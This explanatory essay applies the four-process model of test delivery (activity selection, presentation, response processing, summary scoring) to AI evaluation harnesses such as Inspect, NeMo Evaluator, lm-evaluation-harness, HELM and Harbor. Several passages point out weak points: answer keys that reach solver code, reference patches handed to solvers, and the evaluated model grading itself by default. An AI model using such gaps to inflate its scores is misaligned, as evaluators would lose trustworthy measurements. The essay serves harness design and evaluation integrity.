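# The four-process architecture of assessment delivery, applied to AI evaluation harnesses

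## What are the four processes of an assessment, and what passes between them?

The four-process architecture is a general description of how a test is delivered and scored. It divides the work into choosing a task, presenting it, evaluating the response, and accumulating the evaluations. It comes from educational testing, and Almond, Steinberg and Mislevy set it out in full in *Enhancing the Design and Delivery of Assessment Systems* (2002). They wanted one framework for both entrance examinations and tutoring programs, so that tasks written for one could be used in the other.

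People who test AI systems have the same work to divide, and software does nearly all of it. A harness is the software that runs an evaluation. It loads tasks, runs the model, grades the output and reports scores. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework, is one example. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. The scaffold is the code around the model (its prompts, tools, loop and memory management) that makes it an agent. An agent's commands usually run in a sandbox, which is an environment, most often a container, meant to isolate them from everything else. The 2002 paper is about people sitting tests, so applying it to harnesses and sandboxes extends it beyond its original subject.

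### The processes, the messages and the library

Almond and colleagues say that every assessment contains all four processes, if only in trivial form. Their examples range from a medical school entrance exam to a parent riding with a newly licensed child. The parent picks a road, notices a late brake, and gradually forms a view of whether the child drives safely.

Activity selection determines which task comes next and when to stop. It sends *instructions* to presentation, which include at least the next task's identifier and sometimes a time-out or an administrative command. Presentation gives the participant the task and records what they produce. This *work product* can be as small as a ticked option or as large as the full activity trace of a simulator.

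Response processing evaluates one work product and records its relevant features as *observations*, for instance that the answer was correct. (AI researchers often use "observation" for what an agent perceives, but here it always means a graded feature of a work product.) Summary scoring combines observations from many tasks into the *scoring record*, the current estimate of the participant's proficiency. Activity selection can use that record to choose the next task.

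Two actors, the administrator and the participant, are outside the loop. The administrator starts and configures the assessment, deciding for example whether participants see feedback after each item. The participant takes the test. Almond and colleagues describe the participant as a person, but in an AI evaluation it is a model, or a model with its scaffold.

A scoring record can be as simple as the one for a percent-correct test, which consists of two counts, tasks attempted and tasks answered correctly, with every task given a weight of one. The accuracy figure on an AI benchmark is a record of this kind. A scoring record can also be as complex as a probability distribution over many related skills.

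All four processes draw on a shared database, the task/evidence composite library. Each composite in the library holds what the four processes need to handle one task. The examples in the table come from the paper's running case, a test of Chinese characters.

| Process | What the library holds for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Activity selection | Task description properties | How common the character is |
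| Presentation | Task materials and environment variables | The picture or sound clip; whether a hint is available |
| Response processing | Evidence rule data | The correct option |
| Summary scoring | Weights of evidence | The item's estimated difficulty |

### One cycle of a selection test

Suppose the test has to select among many candidates quickly and cheaply, and report a single score at the end. Almond and colleagues give it two types of task. In one, the participant sees a picture of one or more characters and types the pronunciation. In the other, the participant hears a character and an example of its use, then picks the written form from a list. One cycle goes as follows.

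1. Activity selection picks a task from the library. It checks the description properties to keep the content balanced; a rule might require at least five very common characters, ten common, ten uncommon and five rare. In an adaptive test, where earlier results determine what comes next, it also looks for a task that would be informative given the answers so far. For this it sends a query to summary scoring, because the expected gain depends both on the current scoring record and on the task's weights.
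2. Activity selection sends the task's identifier to presentation, which fetches the picture or the sound clip and sets display options such as screen resolution.
3. The participant answers. Presentation stores the answer as a work product, either a typed string or a tag for the chosen option, and passes it on.
4. Response processing looks up the key in the evidence rule data, compares it with the work product, and sets one observation, "correct", to true or false.
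5. Summary scoring updates the scoring record, which here is a probability distribution over a single number, θ, the participant's overall proficiency. The weights of evidence are item parameters from item response theory, a family of statistical models that relate the chance of a right answer to the test-taker's proficiency and the item's properties.
6. Activity selection picks another task, or stops because the estimate of θ is precise enough.

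The fifth step updates the belief about θ using Bayes' theorem. If x is the new observation, then p(θ | x) ∝ p(θ) · P(x | θ). The new belief about each value of θ is the old belief multiplied by the probability of x at that value, rescaled so that the total is one. For example, suppose a participant is equally likely to be strong or weak, and strong participants answer an item correctly 80% of the time and weak ones 40%. A correct answer then raises the probability of "strong" from one half to two thirds, which is the starting point for the next update.

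### The same tasks in a tutoring system

The second use in the paper is a drill-and-practice program for people learning to read and write the characters. A single score is of little help to a learner who wants to know what went wrong. Comparability between participants, which a selection test cannot do without, hardly matters, so learners may choose their own order and request help. (Educators call such help "scaffolding", which has nothing to do with an agent's scaffold.)

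The character-identification task carries over almost unchanged, except that someone must now write wrong options that each reveal a particular mistake. If the learner hears *rén*, "man", choosing the character for *rèn*, "appoint", suggests they confused the tones, while choosing *rù*, "enter", suggests they confused the stroke order. The program also adds tasks in which the learner reads a character aloud or draws it, so some work products are now sound recordings or pictures.

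Most of the changes come after the learner answers. Response processing has to identify the kind of mistake, which for speech and drawings requires human raters or recognition software. The scoring record grows from one variable to several. One version keeps a variable for each vocabulary set, with four possible values: the learner has mastered both reading and writing the set, only reading, only writing, or neither. Another version keeps a variable for each skill, such as telling tones apart. Because these skills tend to be correlated, summary scoring then needs a statistical model of how they depend on one another.

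The rule for activity selection also changes. It can choose a task from the first vocabulary set the learner has not yet mastered, or concentrate on the learner's weakest skill. In the vocabulary-set version, the diagnostic observations, which are used only to explain the mistake just made, go directly to activity selection and never enter the scoring record.

Reuse also works in the other direction. A college that wanted a Chinese placement examination could take over the tutor's tasks, define a scoring record with fewer variables that it could measure more reliably, and supply new rules for grading and accumulating. It would not have to rewrite the tasks, though it might need to add some evidence rule data. In this architecture, a task acquires a purpose only when a designer links it to a way of interpreting the response.

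### Synchronous and asynchronous operation

In the synchronous mode, presentation starts a new task only after response processing and summary scoring have finished with the previous one. The messages go around the loop in the order of the six steps above.

The asynchronous mode suits long tasks in rich environments. For example, presentation might launch a simulator and emit a work product whenever the participant completes a suitable stage. Grading and accumulation run during the task, while activity selection monitors the scoring record and may let the work continue, declare that time is up, or interrupt with something else. In the Chinese tutor, activity selection can send a "give hint" message, and presentation then offers the phonetic transcription. The work product carries a flag showing that the learner had a hint, because a hint makes a correct answer weaker evidence.

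An agent that spends hours in a sandbox looks more like the participant in the simulator than like someone ticking boxes, though many evaluations still grade nothing until the run ends. The architecture allows grading during or after the run, and it doesn't fix how soon each process follows the one before. *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design* (Mislevy and Riconscente, 2005) notes that the interval between grading a response and accumulating the result could be milliseconds or weeks. The rule for selecting tasks limits this delay. A test with a fixed list of tasks can leave all its grading until afterwards, but an adaptive test cannot choose its next task until it has the grades that choice depends on.

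### Why response processing stands apart from its neighbours

Most delivery systems of the time captured an answer and marked it in one step. Almond and colleagues separate the two steps and highlight this as a big difference from that practice, though they concede that the separation can seem pointless when marking means comparing a string with a key. They separate the steps mainly to allow reuse. When marking is separate from presentation, a designer can replace human raters of pronunciation with speech recognition without changing the task, or translate the instructions for another country without changing the marking.

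It is harder to decide exactly where to divide the work, as the paper acknowledges. In the listening task, if presentation reported only "right" or "wrong", that would be enough for the selection test, but the tutor could not recover which mistake the learner made. If presentation reported the screen position of the mouse click, nobody could interpret the result without knowing the layout of that screen. The paper's compromise is for presentation to work out which option was clicked and pass on that option's identifier, without judging whether it is correct.

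Drawn Chinese characters raise the same problem, and solving it costs money. A static picture loses the order of the strokes, which is part of writing Chinese correctly and the main difference between the characters for "man" and "enter". Recording the strokes requires a graphics tablet at every test station, because drawing with a mouse is too different from writing. Brush and paper are cheaper and closer to the real skill, but a scan captures only the picture. Almond and colleagues conclude that the form of the work product will be a compromise between the evidence subject experts want and what system designers can afford. This compromise also limits re-scoring (grading stored work products again without rerunning the participant), which can't recover anything that presentation didn't capture.

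Response processing produces observations about individual pieces of work, while summary scoring produces a record about the participant. Separating them lets the system comment on a task immediately and report on proficiency later, and the two kinds of feedback need not use the same observations. The system can run two graders on one work product at once, one for the comment and one for the score. A designer who wants to weight the tasks differently, or to replace percent correct with a statistical model, can often reuse the existing observations.

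The four processes don't have to be four separate programs. Almond and colleagues say that any of them may be manual, and that distinguishing them conceptually preserves the potential for reuse even if a designer implements them all in the same way. This would also apply to a single program that does all four jobs, provided its designers know which part does which.

The paper argues from hypothetical examples and measures nothing, so it doesn't show how much the separation saves. It also describes how presentation can alter the weights of evidence that summary scoring should use, even when the boundary between the processes is clean. Reading-comprehension questions tend to be harder on a screen than on paper, and access to a tool such as a dictionary can change both how hard a task is and which skill it tests. By the same reasoning, a difficulty estimate for a coding task may stop being valid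 once the agent gets a better set of tools.

### Where the architecture comes from, and where it went

The four processes are the delivery stage of evidence-centered design, a method in which test designers start from the claims they want to make about people and work backwards to tasks that could support them. The designers record their decisions in six models. The student model specifies the proficiencies to measure and so determines the variables in the scoring record. A task model describes a family of tasks: the materials, the form of the work product, and the variables that characterise each task. An evidence model contains the rules for turning a work product into observations, which correspond to response processing, and the statistical model for updating the scoring record, which corresponds to summary scoring. The assembly model sets the strategy and constraints for activity selection.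 The presentation model specifies how a task should appear in a given medium, such as paper or a screen. The delivery model combines the other five and adds whatever affects the whole test, such as security. Mislevy and Riconscente call response processing "evidence identification" and summary scoring "evidence accumulation", and both pairs of names appear in the literature.

The architecture was put to practical use before the 2002 paper appeared. In May 2000 the IMS consortium, a standards body for educational technology, released the first version of Question and Test Interoperability (QTI), a file format that lets one vendor's testing system read another's questions. Smythe and Roberts report in *An Overview of the IMS Question & Test Interoperability Specification* that QTI's information model was based on the four-process model, which ETS had submitted to IMS for adoption. The first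 version separated response processing from presentation, and item-level processing from processing for the whole test. To release a specification quickly, IMS left out scoring weights, the examinee's record, activity selection and accumulation.

In *Digital Assessment in IMS Ecosystems*, Smythe follows QTI through to a third version, which went to public review in 2020, and credits the format's longevity to the ETS research. He is the consortium's chief architect, so he isn't neutral, but twenty years of revisions do suggest that test vendors found the format worth keeping. Activity selection later got its own specification, IMS Global's *IMS Computer Adaptive Testing (CAT) Service v1.0* (2021), which defines the data that a delivery system exchanges with a separate engine that picks the items. The engine's algorithm can stay secret because the delivery system only needs a definition of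 what to send and what it will get back.

### Evidence-centered design and AI benchmarks

Researchers have already applied the design half of the method to AI. *ECBD* (Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design; Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adapts evidence-centered design to benchmarks for language models. Its five modules derive from five of the six design models: capability (from the student model), content (from the task model), adaptation (from the presentation model), and assembly and evidence (from the models of the same names). For each module, benchmark designers have to describe their choices, justify them, and support the justification with evidence. The evidence module keeps the distinction between extracting evidence from a single response and accumulating it over many, which is also the distinction between response processing and summary scoring.

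None of ECBD's five modules corresponds to the delivery model, the four processes, or the messages between them. ECBD is a framework for deciding what a benchmark should contain and documenting why. It does not cover how a harness should pass a transcript to a grader or when to choose the next task.

The case studies by Liu and colleagues touch on several of the same connections between processes. They cover three benchmarks: BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions; SuperGLUE, eight language-understanding datasets; and HELM, a much broader suite. HELM uses at most 1,000 items per dataset, but Liu and colleagues found no explanation of exactly how its designers select them. Only HELM prescribes how to prompt a model, with five fixed examples per dataset. BoolQ and SuperGLUE leave prompting to whoever runs the test, which makes scores from different users hard to compare. All three grade with automatic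 metrics and combine the results by averaging or with similar functions. Where their designers gave a reason, it was mostly that the method was standard or followed earlier work.

Liu and colleagues read the paper that introduced each benchmark and deliberately excluded the code repositories, so their findings cover only what designers wrote down. Determining whether the software behind a benchmark keeps selection, presentation, grading and scoring separate requires examining the harnesses themselves. Neither Almond and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues map the four processes to harness components.

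## Which parts of Inspect carry out each process?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* guide describes an evaluation as having three parts: a dataset that provides labelled samples, a solver that produces an answer for each sample, and a scorer that evaluates the answers. Inspect's developers use their own vocabulary, so matching these parts to the four processes requires interpretation.

An Inspect `Task` is a whole test. A single item, which Almond and colleagues would call a task, is a *sample* in Inspect, and one repetition of a sample is an *epoch*.

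Inspect also changes fast. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) lists eleven releases between 6 and 31 October 2026. The features below are those of the last one, version 0.3.287, except where an earlier date appears.

### One sample from dataset to report

Capture the flag is a computer-security exercise in which a player searches a machine for a secret string, the flag. In the guide's example, the model has a Linux container, separate tools for running shell commands and Python, a limit of 30 messages, and up to three attempts to submit the flag. Suppose the flag in one sample is in a locked archive, and the user wants five epochs of every sample.

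1. Activity selection comes first. Inspect reads the dataset file, makes a `Sample` from each record, and applies the user's settings. `limit` caps the number of samples, `sample_id` picks out particular ones, `sample_shuffle` changes their order, and `epochs` sets the number of repetitions.
2. Presentation begins with the sandbox. Inspect starts a Docker container, copies the archive into it, and runs the sample's setup script, which has five minutes to finish.
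3. Inspect creates a `TaskState`, an object that holds the conversation and the model's latest output, and hands it to the solver. The solver here is `react()`, a built-in agent. It calls the model, runs the command the model asks for inside the container, adds the result to the conversation, and calls the model again. This is still presentation, although `react()` is also the model's scaffold.
4. The model submits a string. Because it has three attempts, `react()` needs to know at once whether the string is right, so some response processing happens in the middle of presentation. After a wrong submission the model can try again.
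5. Once the solver has finished, Inspect passes the `TaskState` and the sample's target to the scorer, `includes()`. The scorer checks whether the flag occurs in the submitted answer and returns a `Score` with the value "C" for correct or "I" for incorrect. This is response processing too, now in a component of its own.
6. Inspect records the sample, its transcript and its score in a log. The task's cleanup function runs only after the scorer, so a scorer can still look inside the container.
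7. Summary scoring has two stages. A reducer combines the five epochs of one sample into a single score. The default reducer is the mean, so finding the flag in three epochs out of five gives 0.6. Metrics then combine the samples. `includes()` comes with two metrics, accuracy and its standard error, and Inspect writes both to the log along with a record of which figure is the headline.

The architecture of Almond and colleagues allows feedback from the last step to the first, but Inspect has none by default. The user chooses the whole list of samples before the first container starts, and Inspect can run many samples in parallel because none depends on another's result. A user who wants feedback can supply early-stopping callbacks or a *sample source*, which generates samples during the run.

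### A Sample as a task/evidence composite

Inspect's closest equivalent to a task/evidence composite is the `Sample`. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.dataset* reference lists ten fields for it, and eight of them clearly correspond to parts of the composite.

| Data in the composite | Process that uses it | Fields of a `Sample` | In the capture-the-flag sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description properties | Activity selection | `id`, `metadata` | An identifier; a category such as "forensics" |
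| Task materials and environment variables | Presentation | `input`, `choices`, `files`, `setup`, `sandbox` | The challenge text, the archive, the setup script, the Docker configuration |
| Evidence rule data | Response processing | `target` | The flag |
| Weights of evidence | Summary scoring | None | None |

The other two fields are `description` and `checkpoint`. `description` briefly states what the agent must do in the sample, which helps people read the log. `checkpoint` controls how Inspect saves an unfinished run, which helps people recover from crashes.

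The `metadata` field has more uses than the table suggests, because it accepts anything and all four processes can read it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Datasets* guide shows a user filtering a dataset by a category stored there, which is activity selection. The `prompt_template()` solver can insert metadata into the prompt, which is presentation. In the same guide's example for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, the unit tests that determine whether an answer is correct go into `metadata`, while `target`, the field meant for such data, holds a reference solution. Metrics can also group samples by a metadata key. Only the names the author chooses distinguish one process's entries from another's.

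Inspect has no standard field for weights of evidence. Some datasets include difficulty as metadata, which helps users choose samples but doesn't affect how much a correct answer counts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Dataset Processing* page, which documents an extension for Inspect, explains how to filter samples by a metadata entry such as `skills.pwn.difficulty`.

With the default accuracy metric, every sample therefore has a weight of one, as in the percent-correct test of Almond and colleagues. A user can change the weights indirectly through `grouped()`, which computes a metric for each group of samples and can then average the groups. For example, if a model gets 80% of 90 easy samples and 20% of 10 hard ones correct, its accuracy is 74% averaged over samples. It falls to 50% when averaged over the two groups, because each hard sample then counts nine times as much as an easy one.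 That factor comes only from the group sizes and doesn't reflect how informative a hard sample is. One built-in metric, `perplexity_per_token`, measures how well a model predicts a text and explicitly weights each sample by its number of tokens, which it gets from the run.

An author who wants proper weights can already build them in Inspect by declaring a typed, read-only structure for `metadata` that includes an estimated difficulty, then writing a custom metric that uses the estimate. But another group's tools would have no way to locate that estimate.

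A separate table, with an entry for each combination of sample, solver and scorer, might be a better place to store the weights than a new field on `Sample`. A difficulty estimate depends on the agent's tools, but a `Sample` stays the same whichever solver runs it.

### How well the parts fit the processes

The next table extends the comparison from the data to the components, and includes the messages that pass between the processes.

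| In the architecture | In Inspect | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity selection | The dataset, its order, and the settings that limit or repeat samples | Partial | The user fixes the list in advance, unless the task has a sample source or early stopping |
| Presentation | Solver, tools and sandbox | Partial | The solver presents the sample and may also be the agent's scaffold |
| Work product | `TaskState` during the run, the log afterwards | Good for text, poor for files | The conversation is there, but the sandbox's files are not |
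| Response processing | Scorer | Good | It receives one sample's `TaskState` and target, and returns a `Score` |
| Observation | `Score` | Good | It holds a value for one piece of work, with optional details |
| Summary scoring | Reducers and metrics | Good in role, narrow in content | They combine scores, but without weights or a model of proficiency |
| Scoring record | The results in the log | Partial | They summarise one finished run |

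`message_limit`, `token_limit`, `time_limit` and `cost_limit` fit activity selection better than presentation. The administrator sets these limits, which cap the work on a single sample. They resemble the time-out that activity selection can include in its instructions to presentation.

`TaskState` holds more than a work product. Besides the conversation and the output, it contains the original input, the metadata, the list of available tools, the target (the answer key), and any scores so far. The solver and the scorer both work on the same object, so the code that presents a sample can always read the target. The model sees the target only if the solver puts it into the conversation, and it is up to the solver's author to keep it out.

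None of the `TaskState` fields that the UK AI Security Institute describes holds the sandbox's files, so a scorer that needs them has to examine the container while it still exists. Each `TaskState` does have a store for data that solvers and tools share, and according to the Institute's *inspect_ai.util* reference, Inspect records every change to the store in the transcript. A solver could therefore preserve an important file by copying its contents into the store before finishing, but only if the solver's author knows in advance which file a future grader will need.

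A `Score` corresponds closely to an observation. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Custom Scorers* guide, its value can be a letter, a number, or a dictionary of several values, so one piece of work can yield several observations. A `Score` can also include the text the scorer extracted, an explanation, and a reason for a failure. The Institute urges people who write scorers to record the extracted text whenever a scorer looks for an answer inside a longer response. With that text, they can check whether the model was wrong or the extraction failed.

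Inspect's code separates response processing from summary scoring more clearly than its vocabulary does. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring* overview uses "scoring" both for turning one output into a `Score` and for aggregating scores into metrics. A scorer, which grades individual responses, also declares default metrics for aggregating the scores, but a `Task` can override those metrics.

For summarizing scores, the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* guide covers averages, standard errors, confidence intervals, frequencies and a measure of agreement between graders. The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average score, and none of these metrics estimates a proficiency like the θ of the Chinese character test. A custom metric could, because a metric is a Python function that receives the list of scores.

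### What Inspect already keeps apart

A user can replace the solver when starting an evaluation, without editing the dataset or the scorer. A `Task` also has a separate `setup` step for any preparation that the test requires whichever agent takes it. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai* reference specifies that this step always runs, even when the user has replaced the main solver. A task author can therefore put required preparation in `setup` and the parts that others may replace in `solver`. The original architecture didn't need this division within presentation, because a human participant arrives without a scaffold.

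Inspect can also run the model first and grade its answers later. With the `--no-score` option, it writes a log without scores or metrics. The command `inspect score` then grades the stored samples. By default it uses the original evaluation's scorers and metrics, but the user can name a different scorer, either built-in or from a package or local file. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Workflow* guide recommends this arrangement to people developing a scorer, who can try successive versions without paying for the model to answer again.

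The `--overwrite` flag is easy to confuse with the overwrite mode of the `--action` option. The flag applies to the log file. Without it, the command by default leaves the original log unchanged and creates a new one with "-scored" in its name. The `--action` option applies to the scores inside the log. Append mode, the default, keeps the old scores and adds the new ones, while overwrite mode replaces the old scores with the new ones.

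In append mode, Inspect uses the added scorer's own metrics for summary scoring and doesn't apply the original evaluation's metric settings to it. Re-scoring therefore works on a computer that lacks the packages that the original metrics require. However, two results in the same log may differ because their metrics differ, even if both scorers give every sample the same score.

The same functions are available from Python, where a user can run several graders over one log. The Institute's example uses four grader models. Another scorer, `precomputed_scores()`, reads grades from a file and matches them to samples by identifier. Human raters can therefore do the response processing entirely outside Inspect, consistent with Almond and colleagues' rule that any process may be manual. Users can also attach *scanners*, which examine a finished transcript for problems such as refusals or a misconfigured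 environment. A scanner and a scorer can use the same transcript for different purposes, much like the two graders in the 2002 design.

Two fixes from October 2026 show why this separation is useful. Version 0.3.277 corrected two scorers, `exact()` and `f1()`, which had given full marks whenever the target became an empty string after normalisation. Anyone with old logs can re-score them with the corrected scorer. Version 0.3.278 changed the order in which some prompts combine text and images, which may shift results when users repeat those evaluations, according to the changelog. Those users have to run the model again, because their old logs only contain answers to the old prompts.

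Deferred scoring also requires trust in the log, because a log contains more than the work product. It records the model and any grader models, with their settings and server addresses, and re-scoring uses that information unless the user overrides it. The UK AI Security Institute warns users to score only logs they trust. Since version 0.3.286, recomputing a log's metrics no longer imports files or builds models specified in the log, and since 0.3.287 `inspect score` no longer imports a scorer from a file specified there. A user whose scorer is in a local file presumably now has to specify that file explicitly. These changes reduce the risk and make the log more like the passive record that a work product should be.

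### Where one process can do another's work

Inspect's separations are conventions that authors can follow, and the interface offers several ways around them.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Solvers* guide, as it stood in February 2026, describes two ways for a solver to grade. In one, the solver writes grades into the `scores` field of the `TaskState`, and Inspect combines them with any from the scorer. The Institute says that solvers typically leave grading to scorers, but that grading in the solver is more convenient when solving and scoring are closely coupled. For example, a solver that plays a game against the model already has the result. None of the ten releases from 0.3.278 to 0.3.287 lists a change to either method.

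If another user replaces a solver that does its own grading, those grades are lost. A user can apply a different grading rule later by running a new scorer over the log with `inspect score`, but repeating the solver's own grading requires running the solver again.

The other way is to call `score()` while the solver is running. This function applies the task's own scorers to the unfinished work, and the solver can use the result to decide whether to continue. The grading rule stays in the scorer, where users can still replace it, but the decision to continue belongs to activity selection in the four-process architecture.

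The `attempts` setting in the capture-the-flag example has the same effect, and it changes what the final accuracy means. Suppose a model submits the right flag 40% of the time. If its attempts were independent, it would succeed within three attempts about 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). Real attempts are not independent, because the model is told that its last answer was wrong and keeps everything it has discovered. Running three epochs with the `pass_at_3` reducer also estimates the chance of at least one success in three, but each try starts from the beginning without feedback, so the result describes an agent that can't check its answers, whereas the `attempts` figure describes one that can. Allowing several attempts is also hard to combine with deferred scoring, because the agent needs a verdict after each submission.

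Solvers can also control when the model gets help. The *Inspect* guide includes a quiz in which the model may ask for a hint. The solver detects the request, finds the hint in the sample's metadata, and adds it to the conversation. In the Chinese tutor of Almond and colleagues, activity selection offers the hint instead, and a flag in the work product records it. In Inspect, the hint stays in the conversation, where a custom scorer could look for it. A scorer that checks only the final output, such as the built-in `match()`, gives the same credit with or without the hint.

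Multiple-choice questions need a matching solver and scorer. The `multiple_choice()` solver labels the options with letters, and the `choice()` scorer expects those letters in the same order. If the solver has shuffled the options, the scorer has to undo the shuffle before grading. A letter is a weaker identifier than the one Almond and colleagues wanted presentation to report, because it depends on the option's position. Blank options shifted the letters of the answers, so version 0.3.287 had to reject them.

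By default, the participant can end up grading itself. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.scorer* reference, the two built-in model graders use the model assigned the "grader" role or, if there is none, the model under evaluation. The scorer is still a separate component in the code, even when the same model produces and judges the answer. An author can prevent this by making the grader role mandatory, which requires the user to supply a model for it.

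Since version 0.3.281 (15 October 2026), monitors too can call a scoring function. Monitors are experimental components that watch an agent's steps during a run.

The function that allows the most overlap between processes is `enqueue_sample()`, which adds samples to a test in progress. Any solver, scorer or tool can call it, but only in a task that has a sample source, because an ordinary task has a fixed set of samples. A scorer that calls it both grades the last item and chooses the next one. The overlap goes further if an author writes a tool that adds samples. The model decides when to use its tools, so the participant's own actions then help determine what the test contains.

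The administrator can still restrict which added samples run. If the administrator has set a limit on the number of samples, Inspect ignores additions beyond it and issues a warning. If the administrator has asked for particular samples, only matching additions run. Version 0.3.277 added an option to run a sample once under a chosen epoch number, so that a sample source can repeat an item under the item's own identifier. Adding samples midway can complicate the record of a test. Until version 0.3.286, one of Inspect's functions for reading samples from a log missed those that a sample source had added during the run.

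## How do other evaluation harnesses divide the same work?

Inspect has a separate component for most of the four processes, but task authors can bypass this separation. Four other harnesses divide the work differently. NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator runs every problem through a loop of three calls. In lm-evaluation-harness, maintained by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, one configuration file defines a benchmark. HELM, which Liu and colleagues studied as a benchmark, is also a software framework from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), with a separate class for nearly every step. Harbor grew out of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, and packs each task into a directory of files. As with Inspect, matching their components to the four processes requires interpretation.

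### From the question to the grade

NVIDIA's *Architecture* guide describes what NeMo Evaluator does for each repeat of each problem.

1. The loop calls `seed()` with the problem's number and receives the prompt.
2. If the problem needs a sandbox, the loop starts one.
3. The loop calls `solve()`, which runs the model or agent and returns its response.
4. The loop calls `verify()`, which grades the response and returns a reward.
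5. The loop releases the sandbox and stores a record of the step.

The three calls cover only two of the four processes. `seed()` prepares the task, and `solve()` gives it to the participant and captures the response, so both belong to presentation. `verify()` is response processing. Activity selection is little more than the loop's counter. Summary scoring has its own package, with functions for confidence intervals, breakdowns by category, and pass@k, the general form of Inspect's `pass_at_3`.

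According to NVIDIA's *API Reference*, `seed()` returns the prompt, the expected answer and any metadata, such as the problem's category or difficulty. This object contains most of a task/evidence composite, and the loop passes all of it to the solver. As in Inspect, the model sees the answer only if the solver reveals it. NVIDIA could fairly easily withhold the answer from the solver, because the loop already passes it to `verify()` as a separate argument.

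An example in NVIDIA's *Sandbox Orchestration* guide gives the solver a reference solution that nothing in the example needs. It adapts SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair real bugs in open-source Python projects. The solver receives the benchmark's own patch because `seed()` returns it as the expected answer, but `verify()` never uses it. Instead, `verify()` applies a patch file in the agent's sandbox and runs the project's tests.

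In lm-evaluation-harness, one file usually holds the rules for a whole benchmark. EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture* guide defines a task as a dataset, a prompt template and a scoring configuration. (Like Inspect, EleutherAI uses "task" for a whole test.) In a short example from EleutherAI's *Custom Metrics and Filters* guide, the file names a dataset of maths problems, puts "Solve:" before each problem, and points to the field with the answer. It also specifies a filter that extracts a number from the response and a metric that accepts any number within 0.01 of the answer. The prompt belongs to presentation, while the filter and the metric belong to response processing.

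For multiple-choice tasks, the harness gets the log-probability that the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt, and the most probable option counts as the model's choice. The model writes no text, so the work product is a list of numbers, which a grader that takes text as input can't use.

HELM separates the questions from the way they are asked. Stanford CRFM's *Code Structure* guide describes a chain of classes. A *scenario* supplies the items, each with an input and reference answers, which can be tagged as correct. An *adapter* turns the items into requests, and its settings include the number of worked examples in the prompt. An *executor* sends the requests to the model and collects the responses. A *metric* then computes statistics such as accuracy. The guide includes a warning that it may be out of date, but the output files listed in Stanford CRFM's *Tutorial*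 still contain the same objects.

The adapter and executor together handle presentation, while the metric handles both response processing and summary scoring. Someone who adds a metric writes a function that evaluates the response to one item, and the same class provides the totals.

Harbor's *Overview* defines a task as an instruction, an environment and a test script. The instruction is a text file, and the environment is often a Dockerfile, which lists the steps for building a container. The task directory can also hold a reference solution and a settings file. Meridian Labs' *Task Format* guide, which covers running Harbor tasks from Inspect, explains that the settings include time limits and hardware requirements and that the solution serves as a sanity check. An agent's attempt at a task is called a *trial*. The test script, `tests/test.sh`, checks the result, and Harbor requires it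 to write a numerical reward to a file at a fixed location.

A Harbor directory closely resembles a task/evidence composite, but each task has its own grading program instead of an answer key for a shared rule. The graders share a reward format.

### What a user can replace

All four harnesses let the user change the participant without rewriting the test. NeMo Evaluator offers the widest choice. Its solvers range from a plain chat request to complete agents such as OpenHands, and the user selects one in a configuration file. The sandbox is just as easy to swap, because its code only starts containers, runs commands, moves files and cleans up. It can be a Docker container on the same machine, a container on a computing cluster or one in Amazon's cloud. Harbor's *Core Concepts* describes agents as programs with their own interface.

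Replacing the grader is harder in NeMo Evaluator because `seed()` and `verify()` are methods of the same class, the environment, so a new grading rule means changing the environment or writing a variant of it. Grading can also depend on the solver in ways that the interface doesn't show. In the SWE-bench example, `verify()` looks for the patch at `/tmp/patch.diff` inside the sandbox, not in the response it receives. With a solver that returned its patch only as text, `verify()` would run the tests on unrepaired code and mark a good patch as a failure.

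In lm-evaluation-harness, the user can change the prompt when starting a run, but doing so may also change the grader. Adding `@mcqa` to a task's name gives a multiple-choice prompt, while `@generate` asks the model to write its answer. EleutherAI's *Migration Guide* says that the format also sets the request type and the scoring. Some coupling is unavoidable, since log-probabilities and written answers need different graders. But comparing the two formats changes both presentation and response processing, so the user can't attribute a difference in accuracy to the prompt alone.

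EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference* describes how a task file can include another file and override particular fields, so a user can change the metric without copying the prompt. A task can also apply several graders to the same responses. In an example from EleutherAI's *Scoring & Metrics* guide, a strict grader requires the words "The answer is" before a number, and a flexible one compares the whole response with the answer and ignores case.

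HELM separates the work further, at least nominally, because each run has separate specifications for the scenario, the adapter and the metrics. A user can write a new adapter specification without changing the scenario, but may also have to change the metrics. Some adapters send one request per item, while others send one for each possible answer, and HELM has a different metric class for the second kind. Its metrics also receive the adapter's specification as an input. HELM therefore has the same dependency as lm-evaluation-harness, but in lm-evaluation-harness the format automatically determines the matching grader, whereas in HELM whoever assembles the run has to pair the adapter with a suitable metric.

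Harbor offers the least freedom within a task. A user can edit the test script without changing the instruction, but the script has to work with the files and programs in that task's container. A benchmark author who wanted to give partial credit in a new way might have to edit every task's script.

Yet Harbor's tasks are easy to reuse in other harnesses. Meridian Labs runs them from Inspect, and NVIDIA includes a solver for Harbor's agents and an example that loads SWE-bench from a Harbor dataset. Unlike Almond and colleagues, Harbor makes tasks reusable by keeping them together with their grading rules, so another harness only has to build the container, run the agent, run the grading script and read the reward. This works well when everyone wants the same grade from the task, but it would not help someone much if they wanted to use the task for a different purpose, as the Chinese tutor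 did with the selection test's items.

### What each harness saves

HELM has the clearest set of records, with a file at nearly every boundary between processes. `scenario.json` identifies the items, and `scenario_state.json` contains every request and its response, which is the work product. `per_instance_stats.json` holds the observations, which are the statistics for each item, and `stats.json` holds the totals. A separate command, `helm-summarize`, reads these files and combines results from several runs. Someone with the files could check an item's grade against the response, or compute a different total from the existing grades.

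NeMo Evaluator stores one record for each pass through the loop. The record contains the prompt, the expected answer, the full response, the reward, and the answer that the grader extracted. It also has separate timings for `seed()`, the model and `verify()`, so a user can tell whether the model or the grader is slowing a run. When several machines share an evaluation, a merge step joins their results and recomputes the overall metrics, so summary scoring can be rerun by itself.

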